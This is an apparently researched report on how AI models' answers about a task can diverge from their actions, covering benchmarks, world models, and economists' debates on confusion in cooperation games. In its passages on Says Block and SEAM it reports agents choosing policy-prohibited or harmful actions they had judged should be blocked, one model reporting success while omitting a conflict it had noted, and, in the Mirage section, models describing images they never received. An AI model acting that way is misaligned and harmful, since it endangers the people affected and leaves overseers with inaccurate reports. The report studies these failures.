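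Li, Yue and colleagues also caution that tasks in their benchmark that need a tool today may not need one later, as models learn to do more without help. They warn that using GPT-5 to produce example solutions and GPT-4.1 to check quality and judge final answers may have biased the results for both models. GPT-5's score of 94.2% is therefore less reliable than the scores of models that weren't used to build the test.

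### Removing or replacing the instructions

Researchers can also study understanding without asking the model about the task. They remove the instructions, or replace them with misleading ones, and see whether performance falls. If it does not, the model was probably relying on something other than the instructions.

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021), by Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick, made it well known that models can be tested with irrelevant or misleading prompts. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a standard test of language understanding. Some of the more than 30 prompts described this task properly, while others were irrelevant or misleading, such as one that asked whether the text was sports news. When the models learned from a small number of worked examples, many of the bad prompts helped them as much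 as the good ones. The pattern also held for GPT-3, then one of the largest models, and for models trained to follow instructions.

Those models could apparently learn the task from the examples and ignore what the prompt asked for. Current models follow instructions far better, so this result is weak evidence about them. But it established that a model can perform well without following the instruction it was given, and researchers have since used the same method on newer systems.

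Centaur is a model that predicts what people will choose in psychological experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented it in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments. Centaur predicted human choices better than models that psychologists had built for particular tasks, and the researchers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

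In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur needed to understand the experiments. Centaur's input is the instructions participants received, followed by a transcript of what a participant saw and did. In one experiment, participants learn which kinds of tree grow well in two gardens. They press one key to plant a tree and another to reject it, and the transcript records each tree, each choice and the points it earned.

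Liu and Ding took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed the input in three ways:

| Version | What Centaur received |
|---|---|
| No instructions | The transcript alone |
| Misleading instruction | The transcript, preceded by an order to output the letter J at every choice |
| Choices only | The sequence of keys that the participant pressed, and nothing else |

Centaur's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. With two keys to choose from, a coin toss gives each a probability of 0.5 and scores 0.69. A model that gives the person's choice a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22.

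Centaur still beat the specialized psychological models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the misleading instruction. With only the sequence of keys, it beat them on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice or switch.

The version with only the keys is the best evidence that Centaur's success on the usual measure does not require understanding the experiment. Nobody could tell from a string of letters that a participant was choosing trees for a garden, yet Centaur predicted some of these choices better than models designed for the task.

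The other two versions are weaker evidence. With the instructions removed, the transcript still describes the trees, the choices and the points, so Centaur could have worked out the task from it. The misleading instruction is an odd test because Centaur is meant to predict what people do. If the participant in the transcript has been pressing both keys, Centaur should ignore an instruction to expect only one. Centaur also made significantly better predictions with the original instructions than with any of the changed versions, so it did use them to some extent.

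Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They gave other language models a description of a well-known learning experiment, without training them on people's choices in it. Some of these models matched human behaviour about as closely as Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that a close match is no evidence that Centaur works as the mind does, because Centaur was trained to produce that match.

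### Answering questions about a missing image

Some models accept images as well as text, and developers test them with questions such as what an X-ray shows. If an evaluator removes the X-ray, a model that understands its situation should say that the image is missing. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models often answer as if the image were there, and many of the answers are right.

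In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested some of the strongest models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with questions about images from 20 fields, but supplied no images. Every model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added the kind of instructions evaluators commonly use, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

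They then measured how much of their accuracy models kept without the images on six widely used benchmarks, three medical and three general. For each model and benchmark, they divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them, so a model that scores 80% with images and 60% without has a ratio of 75%. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks tended to have the highest ratios.

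Part of any such ratio comes from guessing. On questions with four options, a model that guessed at random would get 25% right, which is 31% of an original score of 80%. Some questions also contain useful text, such as a patient's history, and answering from that text is reasonable. The sign of misunderstanding is therefore that the model supports its answer with features of an image it never received, not just that it answers correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these invented descriptions and models' descriptions of real images.

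A further comparison suggests that wrongly assuming an image is present can even help a model answer correctly. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did markedly worse than when the prompt let it assume the image was there. They suspect that an instruction to guess makes models more cautious.

Researchers trained a small text-only model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, on a large set of chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models that could see the images, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Because the model was trained specifically for this benchmark, its success is better evidence about the questions than about how ordinary models behave.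 But it shows that a model can get a top score and write a plausible explanation without any access to what the question is about.

The same behaviour can be harmful outside a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image without supplying the images, and repeated each request 200 times. The diagnoses were heavily biased towards disease, and common ones included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A person whose photograph failed to upload could receive such a diagnosis with no sign that the image was missing.

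Removing the image shows what a model can do without it, but not whether the model ignores the image when it has one, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out. Because an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, the paper compares each model's answers with and without it and treats the result as only indirect evidence.

Images make a difference on some tests. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 scored 80.89 on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with their images and 67.56 without. On questions from another medical journal, *JAMA*, models' scores stayed fairly stable without the images. Part of the difference thus lies in the questions, because a model that interprets images well and one that barely uses them will score about the same on a benchmark that models can answer from text alone.

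The problem persisted in mid-2026. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested fourteen models on about 19,000 items and found that they answered without relevant visual evidence 57% to 75% of the time. A separate program that checks whether the image matches the question, and withholds the answer if it does not, cut this rate to 7.5%.

Training can also help. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes models trained on examples with blank or unrelated images, where the right response was to decline. Afterwards, they no longer answered questions about blank images, but they still answered some questions when given the wrong image of the right kind, such as a different scan. The training also made them sometimes decline when the image was correct. Blank images are therefore an easy test, and a model that passes it may still answer questions about the wrong patient's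 X-ray.

### When a cautious answer suits most cases

An evaluator can also keep the task the same and vary the situation until a fixed habit gives the wrong action. *CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) does this with a cooperative game. A traveller has to pass through two gates, and two other players each hold a lever that keeps one gate open. If a player lets go too early, the gate closes and the traveller is stuck. The players can see only five squares in any direction. A player with a lever should hold it until they see the traveller cross, then release it.

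The researchers varied whether the traveller had crossed and whether the player could see the gate. The table shows why they needed all four combinations.

| How a model might choose | Crossed, in view | Crossed, out of view | Not crossed, in view | Not crossed, out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice | Release | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Always holds | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Releases if the traveller has crossed | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
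| Releases if the gate is in view | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

Majumdar and colleagues showed pictures of the game to four small open models: Qwen2-VL, Gemma-4-E4B, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and InternVL2.5. All four always answered that the player should hold the lever. That answer is right in three of the four columns and about two-thirds of all cases. If the researchers had left out the cases where the player saw the crossing, every model would have scored perfectly on caution.

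According to Majumdar and colleagues' answer key, players with levers should still hold them when there is no crossing, so only cases with a crossing in view can reveal a model that holds by default. Majumdar and colleagues nevertheless write that this safe default becomes wrong in the cases without a crossing. Those cases are still useful because they reveal a model that releases the lever whenever it can see the gate.

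The researchers also asked the models whether the first player had seen the traveller cross. When the crossing happened out of view, all four models wrongly answered that the player had seen it. Acting on that answer would have meant releasing the lever too early, but they correctly held it every time. When the crossing was in view, they mostly answered correctly but still held the lever, which was now the wrong action.

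Some of the wrong answers may not reflect a real misunderstanding. A third question asked whether the player could tell if the crossing had happened. When the crossing was out of view, Qwen2-VL and Gemma-4-E4B always answered this question correctly, which would be surprising if they believed the player had seen it. They may have misread the question about seeing as asking whether the traveller had crossed. Knowing what the player could tell cannot explain their caution, though, because they were just as cautious when the player had seen everything.

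Majumdar and colleagues tested whether the models used such information when choosing. They trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal activity, and these identified what the player had seen with 78% to 94% accuracy. The researchers then shifted the activity toward or away from the pattern associated with the player having seen the crossing. For the first player, reversing the direction of the shift changed 15% to 41% of the answers about what the player had seen, depending on the model, but at most 5.6% of the answers about what to do.

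The researchers tried to fix the problem with twelve prompts, including some that stated the rule for releasing the lever or gave worked examples. None got any model above 50% accuracy for a player with a lever both when the crossing was in view and when it was not. The habit was therefore hard to change in these models, but they are small, and the study used one simple game. Majumdar and colleagues do not claim that the result holds for much larger models, which earlier research has found to be better at acting on what others know.

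## Why understanding and behaviour come apart

When a model fails a comprehension probe but acts sensibly, its answer and its action are conflicting evidence, and neither directly shows what the model has worked out about the task. At least four explanations are possible, and they predict different behaviour once the situation changes.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists face a similar problem with people. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows that the past tense is "swam". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses this example to explain why a failure does not prove that knowledge is missing. People who know the grammar also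 get lost in sentences with several nested clauses, because their memory is limited.

Firestone wanted researchers to make the same allowance for machines, and took the method from psychologists who study infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they did not expect them to fall, but they stared longer at a puppet show when objects in it floated without support. This suggests that they did expect objects to fall and had dropped their toys because of poor motor control. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a real difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised near people do not learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuitable, so researchers taught one sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar.

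In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define a language model's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, without making any claim about inner knowledge. They note that a student can perform well without competence by cheating, and that an anxious student can fail despite knowing the material. They think researchers testing language models mostly use this distinction between competence and performance to discount successes, and seldom to excuse failures. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also questions the habit of dismissing people's errors as slips while counting a model's errors against it.

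In a paired test, the model's answer and its action are both imperfect evidence of its competence, because a right action may overstate it and a wrong answer may understate it. Li and colleagues therefore treat a perfect score on their questions as performance on the facts they measured, not as complete understanding.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. A person can tell good jokes without being able to state what makes a joke good. Ryle argued that acting skilfully cannot always require consulting a rule first, because consulting a rule also takes skill and would then require another rule. On this view, a model that cannot state the payoffs of a game might still know how to play it. But Ryle also distinguished skill from habit by whether a person adjusts to new circumstances,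 so a model's sensible moves would be evidence of know-how only if they adjusted when the game changed.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) for effective behaviour that does not depend on understanding. Dennett's "competence" is the ability to get something done, which is closer to what Chomsky called performance. Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds though none of them has a plan of the mound. If behaviour like this is common in nature, a model's right actions are weak evidence that it understood the task.

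### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

The invented model from the start of this report cooperates with a partner that copies its last move, but when asked about the payoffs, it answers that mutual defection gives both players their highest payoff. It may be following a learned default and would cooperate whatever the payoffs were. It may understand only part of the game, but enough to choose this action. For example, it may avoid defecting because it has detected that the partner retaliates, while still confusing the payoffs. It may have the correct payoffs available when it chooses a move, but answer questions through a separate process that does not use them. Or the question may be faulty, and a better one would have got the right answer.

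An evaluator can test these explanations by changing the game in two ways. The first change replaces the partner with a player that always defects, so the model should defect too. The second keeps the original partner but swaps the points for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so both players do best when both defect. The evaluator also asks about the original payoffs again in several other ways. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

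| Explanation | Partner always defects | Payoffs swapped | Better questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned default | Still cooperates | Still cooperates | Still wrong |
| Partial understanding | Defects | Still cooperates | Still wrong |
| Separate routes | Defects | Defects | Still wrong |
| Faulty probe | Defects | Defects | Right |

Real results will rarely be this clear. An evaluator who only swapped the payoffs could not tell a default from partial understanding, because the model would keep cooperating in either case. The two differ in degree, since an action that follows a default responds to few or none of the facts. Majumdar and colleagues varied both facts that determined the right choice, so they could tell that the models that always held the lever were following a default.

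Separate routes and a faulty probe predict the same actions, so only further questions can distinguish them, and there might always be a better question. A question can also be harder than the task in ways that are easy to overlook. One obstacle Millière and Rathkopf describe is a limit on how much computation a model may do before it replies. They cite an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about jars that were too small by naming what was too big. With few internal processing steps it preferred "jars", but with more it reached the right answer, "glow sticks". If a model can reason at length before acting but must answer the probe in one word, the two results are not comparable.

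Changing the situation can also introduce a new difficulty. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over puzzles in which the solver sees one string of letters change and must change another string the same way. Language models did well with the ordinary alphabet but worse when researchers shuffled it. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did poorly when they couldn't run code. An evaluator can check for this problem by also testing a change that is equally hard but doesn't alter the right action. If the model fails that test too, the difficulty probably explains the failure.

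### Valid directions from an incomplete map

The best-studied case of partial understanding concerns taxi routes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained models from scratch on directions through Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, June 2024). Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The models learned only to predict the next turn, and never received a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

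Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. For one model, trained only on shortest routes, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and nearly every next turn it chose was legal. Someone who saw only these directions would assume that the model knew the streets.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to explain why legal moves are weak evidence of understanding. In this version, two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full. A test has to check beyond the next move to detect that the model is ignoring the board.

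They therefore compared whole continuations of a route. Let L(q) be the set of legal continuations when the taxi is in state q, meaning at a certain intersection with a certain destination. Let M(s) be the set of continuations that the model considers possible after the route s, which in practice means that it gives every turn a probability above 1%. If two routes s₁ and s₂ both lead to q, a model with the right map should satisfy

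M(s₁) = M(s₂) = L(q).

One of their scores measures how often a model treats two routes to the same state alike. The true map would score 1. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and a model trained on random routes scored 0.50. The researchers drew the map that best fitted the random-route model's directions. It had some streets that pointed the wrong way and others that would have needed flyovers.

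They then added detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there. There was always still a valid route to the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
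| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The model trained on shortest routes fits the pattern for partial understanding. It had learned enough to complete ordinary trips, but not enough to get back on course from a place where no shortest route would have taken it. If it had only followed a default, such as always heading north, it would have failed ordinary trips too.

Vafa and colleagues attributed these failures to incoherent maps. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the models' internal activity and found that this was wrong for the random-route model, which had a map and used it. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from that activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activity so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the goal. In 200 such edits, the model chose the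 correct move from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted the representation of a random intersection.

The model's problem was losing track of where it was. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap, and on long trips, far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection became weak enough for the signals for other intersections to interfere. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in ordinary trips but 5.4% of those in a test with harder trips. Strengthening the correct signal throughout a set of deliberately awkward detours raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.9%, so some of the model's failures were, in Chomsky's terms, failures of performance.

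The test that compared routes to the same place was also partly faulty. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which the random-route model had failed. In every pair, the model's internal activity identified the correct shared intersection after each route. The model failed because the long continuations were difficult. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already adjusted the test trips to make poor long-range planning less likely to look like an error in a model's map.

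The conclusion about the model trained on shortest routes still holds, because by the same standard Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activity. Vafa and colleagues had trained a classifier that found the current intersection in 91% of cases, so the estimate depends on the method, but the model's failure on detours fits the lower figure better. The model did represent the direction of the destination, and this influenced its turns. Together with an incomplete map, that was apparently enough for it to make ordinary trips almost perfectly.

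The two models also differed in size and amount of training data, but those differences probably do not explain the result. A larger model trained on 31 million near-shortest routes also failed completely when half the turns were detours, and Beckmann and colleagues found that much smaller models trained on random routes still had good maps. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to coverage, because random routes reach every part of the city in every order, while sensible routes use only a small part of what is possible. The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello, where a model trained on artificial games coped with forced moves but one trained on championship games did not. A model trained only on good behaviour can therefore learn to behave well without learning the facts that make the behaviour good.

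These models only produce turns or moves, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer, but it scored only 0.21 on treating equivalent sets of clues alike. A model that had located itself correctly still failed the taxi version of that test, so this low score is weak evidence that GPT-4 misunderstood the seating.

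### Judgements that do not govern actions

The most direct evidence that understanding and behaviour follow separate routes comes from the opposite failure, the knowing-doing gap. In *Says Block, Still Acts* (September 2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave three open models scenarios from a simulated workplace. Each scenario included an action that the model could take but that the stated policy prohibited. The researchers asked each model to label the action ALLOW or BLOCK, and separately measured whether it preferred that action to the alternatives.

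Qwen3-32B correctly chose BLOCK when judging the prohibited action but still preferred that action in 16 of 60 test scenarios. Mistral-Small-3.2 did so in 35, and Gemma3-27B in all 60. Loss of the relevant information doesn't seem to explain this, because the information was still present in the models' internal activity when they chose an action. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to detect prohibited actions from a model's internal activity during the judgement, then applied it to the activity during the choice. The classifier's best scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

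The researchers then shifted the internal activity in the direction that made BLOCK more likely. This strongly changed the judgement, but at the standard strength it affected the choice of action only 1% to 4% as much as a direction designed to change the action did. A random shift of the same size is a fairer comparison, since it isn't designed to change the action either. When the judgement and the action were part of one continuous text, shifting the judgement affected the later action no more than a random shift did.

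Written verdicts still influenced the models' choice of action. Putting a BLOCK label in the prompt strongly changed all three models' preferences, even though the internal state that produced such verdicts had little influence on those preferences. The study measured preferences among listed actions in fairly small models, and the scenarios were artificial.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. It consists of office tasks in which each page looks harmless alone but the pages together reveal a danger. In one task, an agent has to book a spa session for a client called Mei. One page gives the temperature of the hot tub as 40 °C, and another records that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. In a safe version of the task, the water is at 32 °C.

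When reasoning models saw all the relevant pages and were asked whether to proceed, they answered STOP on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the safe ones. As agents, the same models carried out 18% to 51% of the harms. In 81% to 89% of those cases, they had answered STOP when asked. They also completed nearly all the safe tasks, so general incompetence does not explain their mistakes.

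Part of this gap may come from what the agents could see. When asked the question, the model saw all the pages at once. An agent had a record of its earlier replies and actions, but it could see only the two previous screenshots and none of its earlier reasoning. Zhou and colleagues interrupted one model just before it confirmed a booking and asked whether the action should go ahead. On harmful tasks, it answered STOP in 29% to 45% of cases when the crucial fact about the person was on the site it was using, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the fact earlier in an email. In the email cases, the model had often lost the fact by then or was not using it.

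In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give a general reason to expect a model's answers about a task to differ from its behaviour. A model answering a question reads a short description and picks from a few replies. An agent built on the same model reads a long stream of input, has many more possible actions and responds to their results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the agent's internal processing may differ too, but accept that their case is preliminary. An evaluator who wants to show that a model uses separate processes for answering and acting should therefore give it the same information, in the same form, in both cases.

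Agents in SEAM sometimes caused harm even when they had the relevant information. One model, a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote down the conflict before confirming in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, then usually reported success without mentioning it. Warnings were also less effective on the screen than in the user's instruction. Agents carried out the harm in 0.9% to 17.0% of runs when the instruction contained a sentence stating the danger, and in 7.4% to 58.3% when the same sentence appeared in an email on the screen. The problem extended beyond safety, since agents in a control experiment exceeded a budget limit shown only on screen in more than 90% of runs.

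For a model to answer wrongly but act well, information about the task would have to affect its actions without affecting its answers. Neither study demonstrates this, but both show that answers and actions can depend on different things, which makes separate routes a reasonable explanation. An evaluator would still have to show that the model's actions depend on a fact that it repeatedly gets wrong. The swapped payoffs test this. If the model starts to defect after the swap and still misstates both sets of payoffs, its moves depend on information that its answers do not express.

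### Whether explaining and acting are generally separate

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) makes the much broader claim that language models have separate pathways for explaining a procedure and carrying it out. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger. But it gave a correct method when asked how to compare decimals, and correctly compared the same two numbers as an example. "Comprehension" here means the ability to explain and "competence" the ability to execute, so the word has a third meaning in this debate.

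Zhang gives three reasons to expect a gap between models' understanding and their behaviour. First, models represent a symbol by averaging over the contexts in which it appears, so their representation of "9.11" mixes its uses as a decimal and as a software version number. Second, their networks can only approximate exact operations such as multiplication. Third, training a model to predict text does not make it use the procedures it describes when it calculates. Zhang concludes that the gap will persist in larger models unless their basic design changes.

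The decimal example is convincing as a single case, but Zhang's conclusion is too broad because the analysis covers only models without tools or written reasoning. Zhang acknowledges that writing out intermediate steps greatly extends what such a network can compute, but classes this as a workaround. An evaluator testing a complete system has little reason to exclude it. Zhang also warns that the evidence for separate pathways relies on a method that simplifies a network's activity and may miss some of its structure.

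More recent results suggest that the gap varies. In SEAM, turning on reasoning reduced one model's rate of harmful actions from 70.9% to 17.5%. Five configurations of proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the harm in at most 3.6% of runs. Three of them did so partly by leaving much of the safe work undone, but GPT-6.1 Sol at its lowest reasoning setting completed 83.6% of the safe tasks. Such large differences would be surprising if the split between explaining and acting were fixed. Zhang's examples also concern models that explain well and execute badly, so they are little evidence of how often the reverse happens.

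### Understanding that does not look human

If models can act on information they do not express well, an evaluator might ask too much by requiring a human-style explanation. One version of this mistake is to assume that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. For example, they argue that a network can add if it gets correct answers by a general method, even an unfamiliar one. A network that only looked up memorized sums could not add, because it would fail on new ones.

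The random-route taxi model illustrates their point. Beckmann and colleagues found that, unlike a street atlas, it groups intersections mainly by which turns are legal there, and less strongly by how close they are on the map. This grouping helps because a model that briefly confuses two intersections in the same group will usually still choose a legal turn. The model uses this representation to find its way along routes it has never encountered.

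This warning limits what an evaluator may conclude from a bad explanation, but a right action does not always show competence. For competence, Millière and Rathkopf require a general and flexible method, which excludes a default that happens to suit one situation. Both taxi models would have failed any test that asked for an answer in words, since they can output only turns. They were equally reliable on ordinary trips, but their reliability differed when one turn in a hundred was a detour.

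## People who act well without grasping the rules

Long before language models were tested on cooperation games, economists argued about whether people who cooperate in them are being kind or have misread the rules. Psychologists had a related argument about people who do a task well but cannot explain how. Both groups came to compare what people did with how well they answered questions, as evaluators now do in a paired test.

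### Kindness or confusion

The economists' argument mostly concerns the public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared pot. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, put economics students in groups of five and gave each of them 60 tokens per round. Players earned one cent for each token they kept. Each token in the pot earned half a cent for every member of the group, including the player who put it there. The table shows one player's earnings in cents.

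| | Other four contribute nothing | Other four contribute everything |
|---|---|---|
| Player keeps all 60 tokens | 60 | 180 |
| Player contributes all 60 tokens | 30 | 150 |

Keeping everything earns the player 30 cents more in either column. But if all five players contribute everything, each gets 150 cents, compared with 60 if nobody contributes. The game is like a prisoner's dilemma with more players. People in these experiments typically start by contributing about half their money, and by the tenth round they still contribute 15% to 25%. Many economists took this as evidence that people have social preferences, meaning they care about fairness or about what others earn.

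Andreoni saw a weakness in that inference. Because the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, a player who misunderstands the game can only err by contributing too much, so the errors look like generosity and do not cancel out.

To separate the two, Andreoni ran three versions of the game with 40 students each. In the first, the ordinary game, players took home what they earned. In the second, their pay depended on how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the best choice, but the total prize was fixed, so the group could no longer gain by cooperating. Most contributions in this version should therefore come from confusion. The third version showed players their rank but paid them their ordinary earnings, to check whether seeing a rank changes behaviour by itself.

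| Version | Share of tokens contributed | Share of choices to contribute something |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.1% | 72.3% |
| Rank shown, ordinary pay | 22.8% | 56.8% |
| Paid by rank | 12.6% | 25.5% |

Andreoni attributed the 25.5% to confusion and the gap between the last two rows, about 31 percentage points, to kindness. The remaining 15.5 points could come from either, so by this estimate kindness accounts for between 43% and about two-thirds of the choices to cooperate in the ordinary game.

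Confusion's share of cooperation also fell as people played, from 81% in the first round to 14% in the tenth. Over the first six rounds, kindness largely replaced confusion, so the share of players who contributed fell only from 80% to 70%, and someone who watched only the contributions would have missed the change.

The method can also misclassify kindness as confusion. One student who was paid by rank chose correctly for half of the game, then gave away every token to "give others a chance". Andreoni's calculation counts this student as confused.

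### Generosity towards computers

Replacing the other players with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution, removes the motive for kindness more directly. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) did this with 72 people in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*. They used a standard procedure in which players state in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. In games between people, many players are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Economists usually attribute this to a concern for fairness.

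About half of the players were conditional cooperators when they played with computers, close to the usual share with people. Players who misunderstood how to maximize their income tended to cooperate more. They had all answered the control questions that economists commonly use to check understanding, so those questions did not ensure that players understood the game. In *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), the University of Oxford's statement on the study, Burton-Chellew suggests that many conditional cooperators think being generous will make them money.

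*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeated the comparison with 845 participants, who each played once with people and once with computers. Before the computer game, they had to click a button to confirm they understood who was in their group. Still, 83% contributed something when playing with computers, and the average contribution was 89% as large as with people. Someone who cares about fairness should match the contributions of people and contribute nothing with computers, but only 7% did.

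Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, asked 616 people whether a player who wants to earn the most in a single round should take the others' contributions into account. The correct answer is no. In Andreoni's payoffs, for example, keeping everything is better by the same amount in both columns. Only 25% answered correctly. Of the rest, 77% had just given money to computers, compared with 49% of those who got it right.

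People who misunderstood the game therefore tended to cooperate more, but half of those who passed the probe still gave money to a machine. Some may have guessed the answer, and others may have understood the payoffs but cooperated out of a habit from everyday life. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* accepts that habit could explain such contributions, but adds that the games would still measure social preferences poorly if it did. A habit that misleads people when they play with computers could also mislead them in a one-off game with strangers.

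### The defence of social preferences

Economists who believe the cooperation is genuine have tried to remove the confusion to see whether people still cooperate. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told about half of their 93 participants that contributing nothing would earn them the most, whatever the others did, and explained why. These participants contributed an average of 7.5 points out of 20 over ten rounds, compared with 9.1 for those who had only the standard instructions. The difference was not statistically significant.

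This is fairly good evidence that many people contribute even when someone has told them the selfish answer. It is weaker evidence that confusion has no effect, because the study was large enough to detect only a large effect. Before adjusting for other factors, it could reliably detect only drops of about 3.4 points or more. The explanation also did not significantly improve people's scores on the control questions, so it may not have removed much confusion.

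In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants more training and required them to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. Participants then contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers, which confusion alone would not explain. By the researchers' own measure, only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other still misunderstood the game. The researchers concluded that choices in these games do reveal motives, and that contributions to computers may come mainly from social norms.

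However, the estimate of confusion depends heavily on the question. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that the experiment with the 4% figure also asked the question from Burton-Chellew and colleagues, which 74% of participants got wrong. The table compares the two questions.

| Question, in simplified form | Correct answer | Share who misunderstood |
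|---|---|---|
| The others have contributed 30. How much should you contribute to earn the most? | Nothing | 4% |
| Does the amount that earns you the most depend on what the others contribute? | No | 74% |

Wang and colleagues considered the second question not directly relevant to misunderstanding the game. Strømland and colleagues reply that anyone who understands the game should answer both questions correctly. They suggest that the second question also identifies people who think their own contribution can influence what others do in the same round. Someone with that false belief can still answer the first question correctly, because it fixes the others' contribution at 30, but might contribute a lot in the real game purely to earn more. The second question is therefore relevant to explaining contributions.

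Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary training, so they could not show that the extra training had reduced confusion. Fosgaard and Wengström also report that measured confusion changes when the instructions describe the same game as taking from the pot instead of giving to it. In *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024), Wang and colleagues say that researchers should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

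Other estimates fall between the two camps. *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* varied how the other players' contributions came about, and attributes at least 40% of conditional cooperation to residual factors such as confusion. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) gave players little information and found that confusion does not necessarily raise contributions. Confusion evidently accounts for much of the cooperation in these games, but not all of it, and nobody has found a test that both camps accept.

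### A preference that was a mistake

The argument extends beyond cooperation. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tried to measure a preference they already knew. They gave people a card that could be exchanged for $2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. A random draw then set an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the stated price, the person sold the card for the offered amount. Otherwise the person kept the card and collected the $2.

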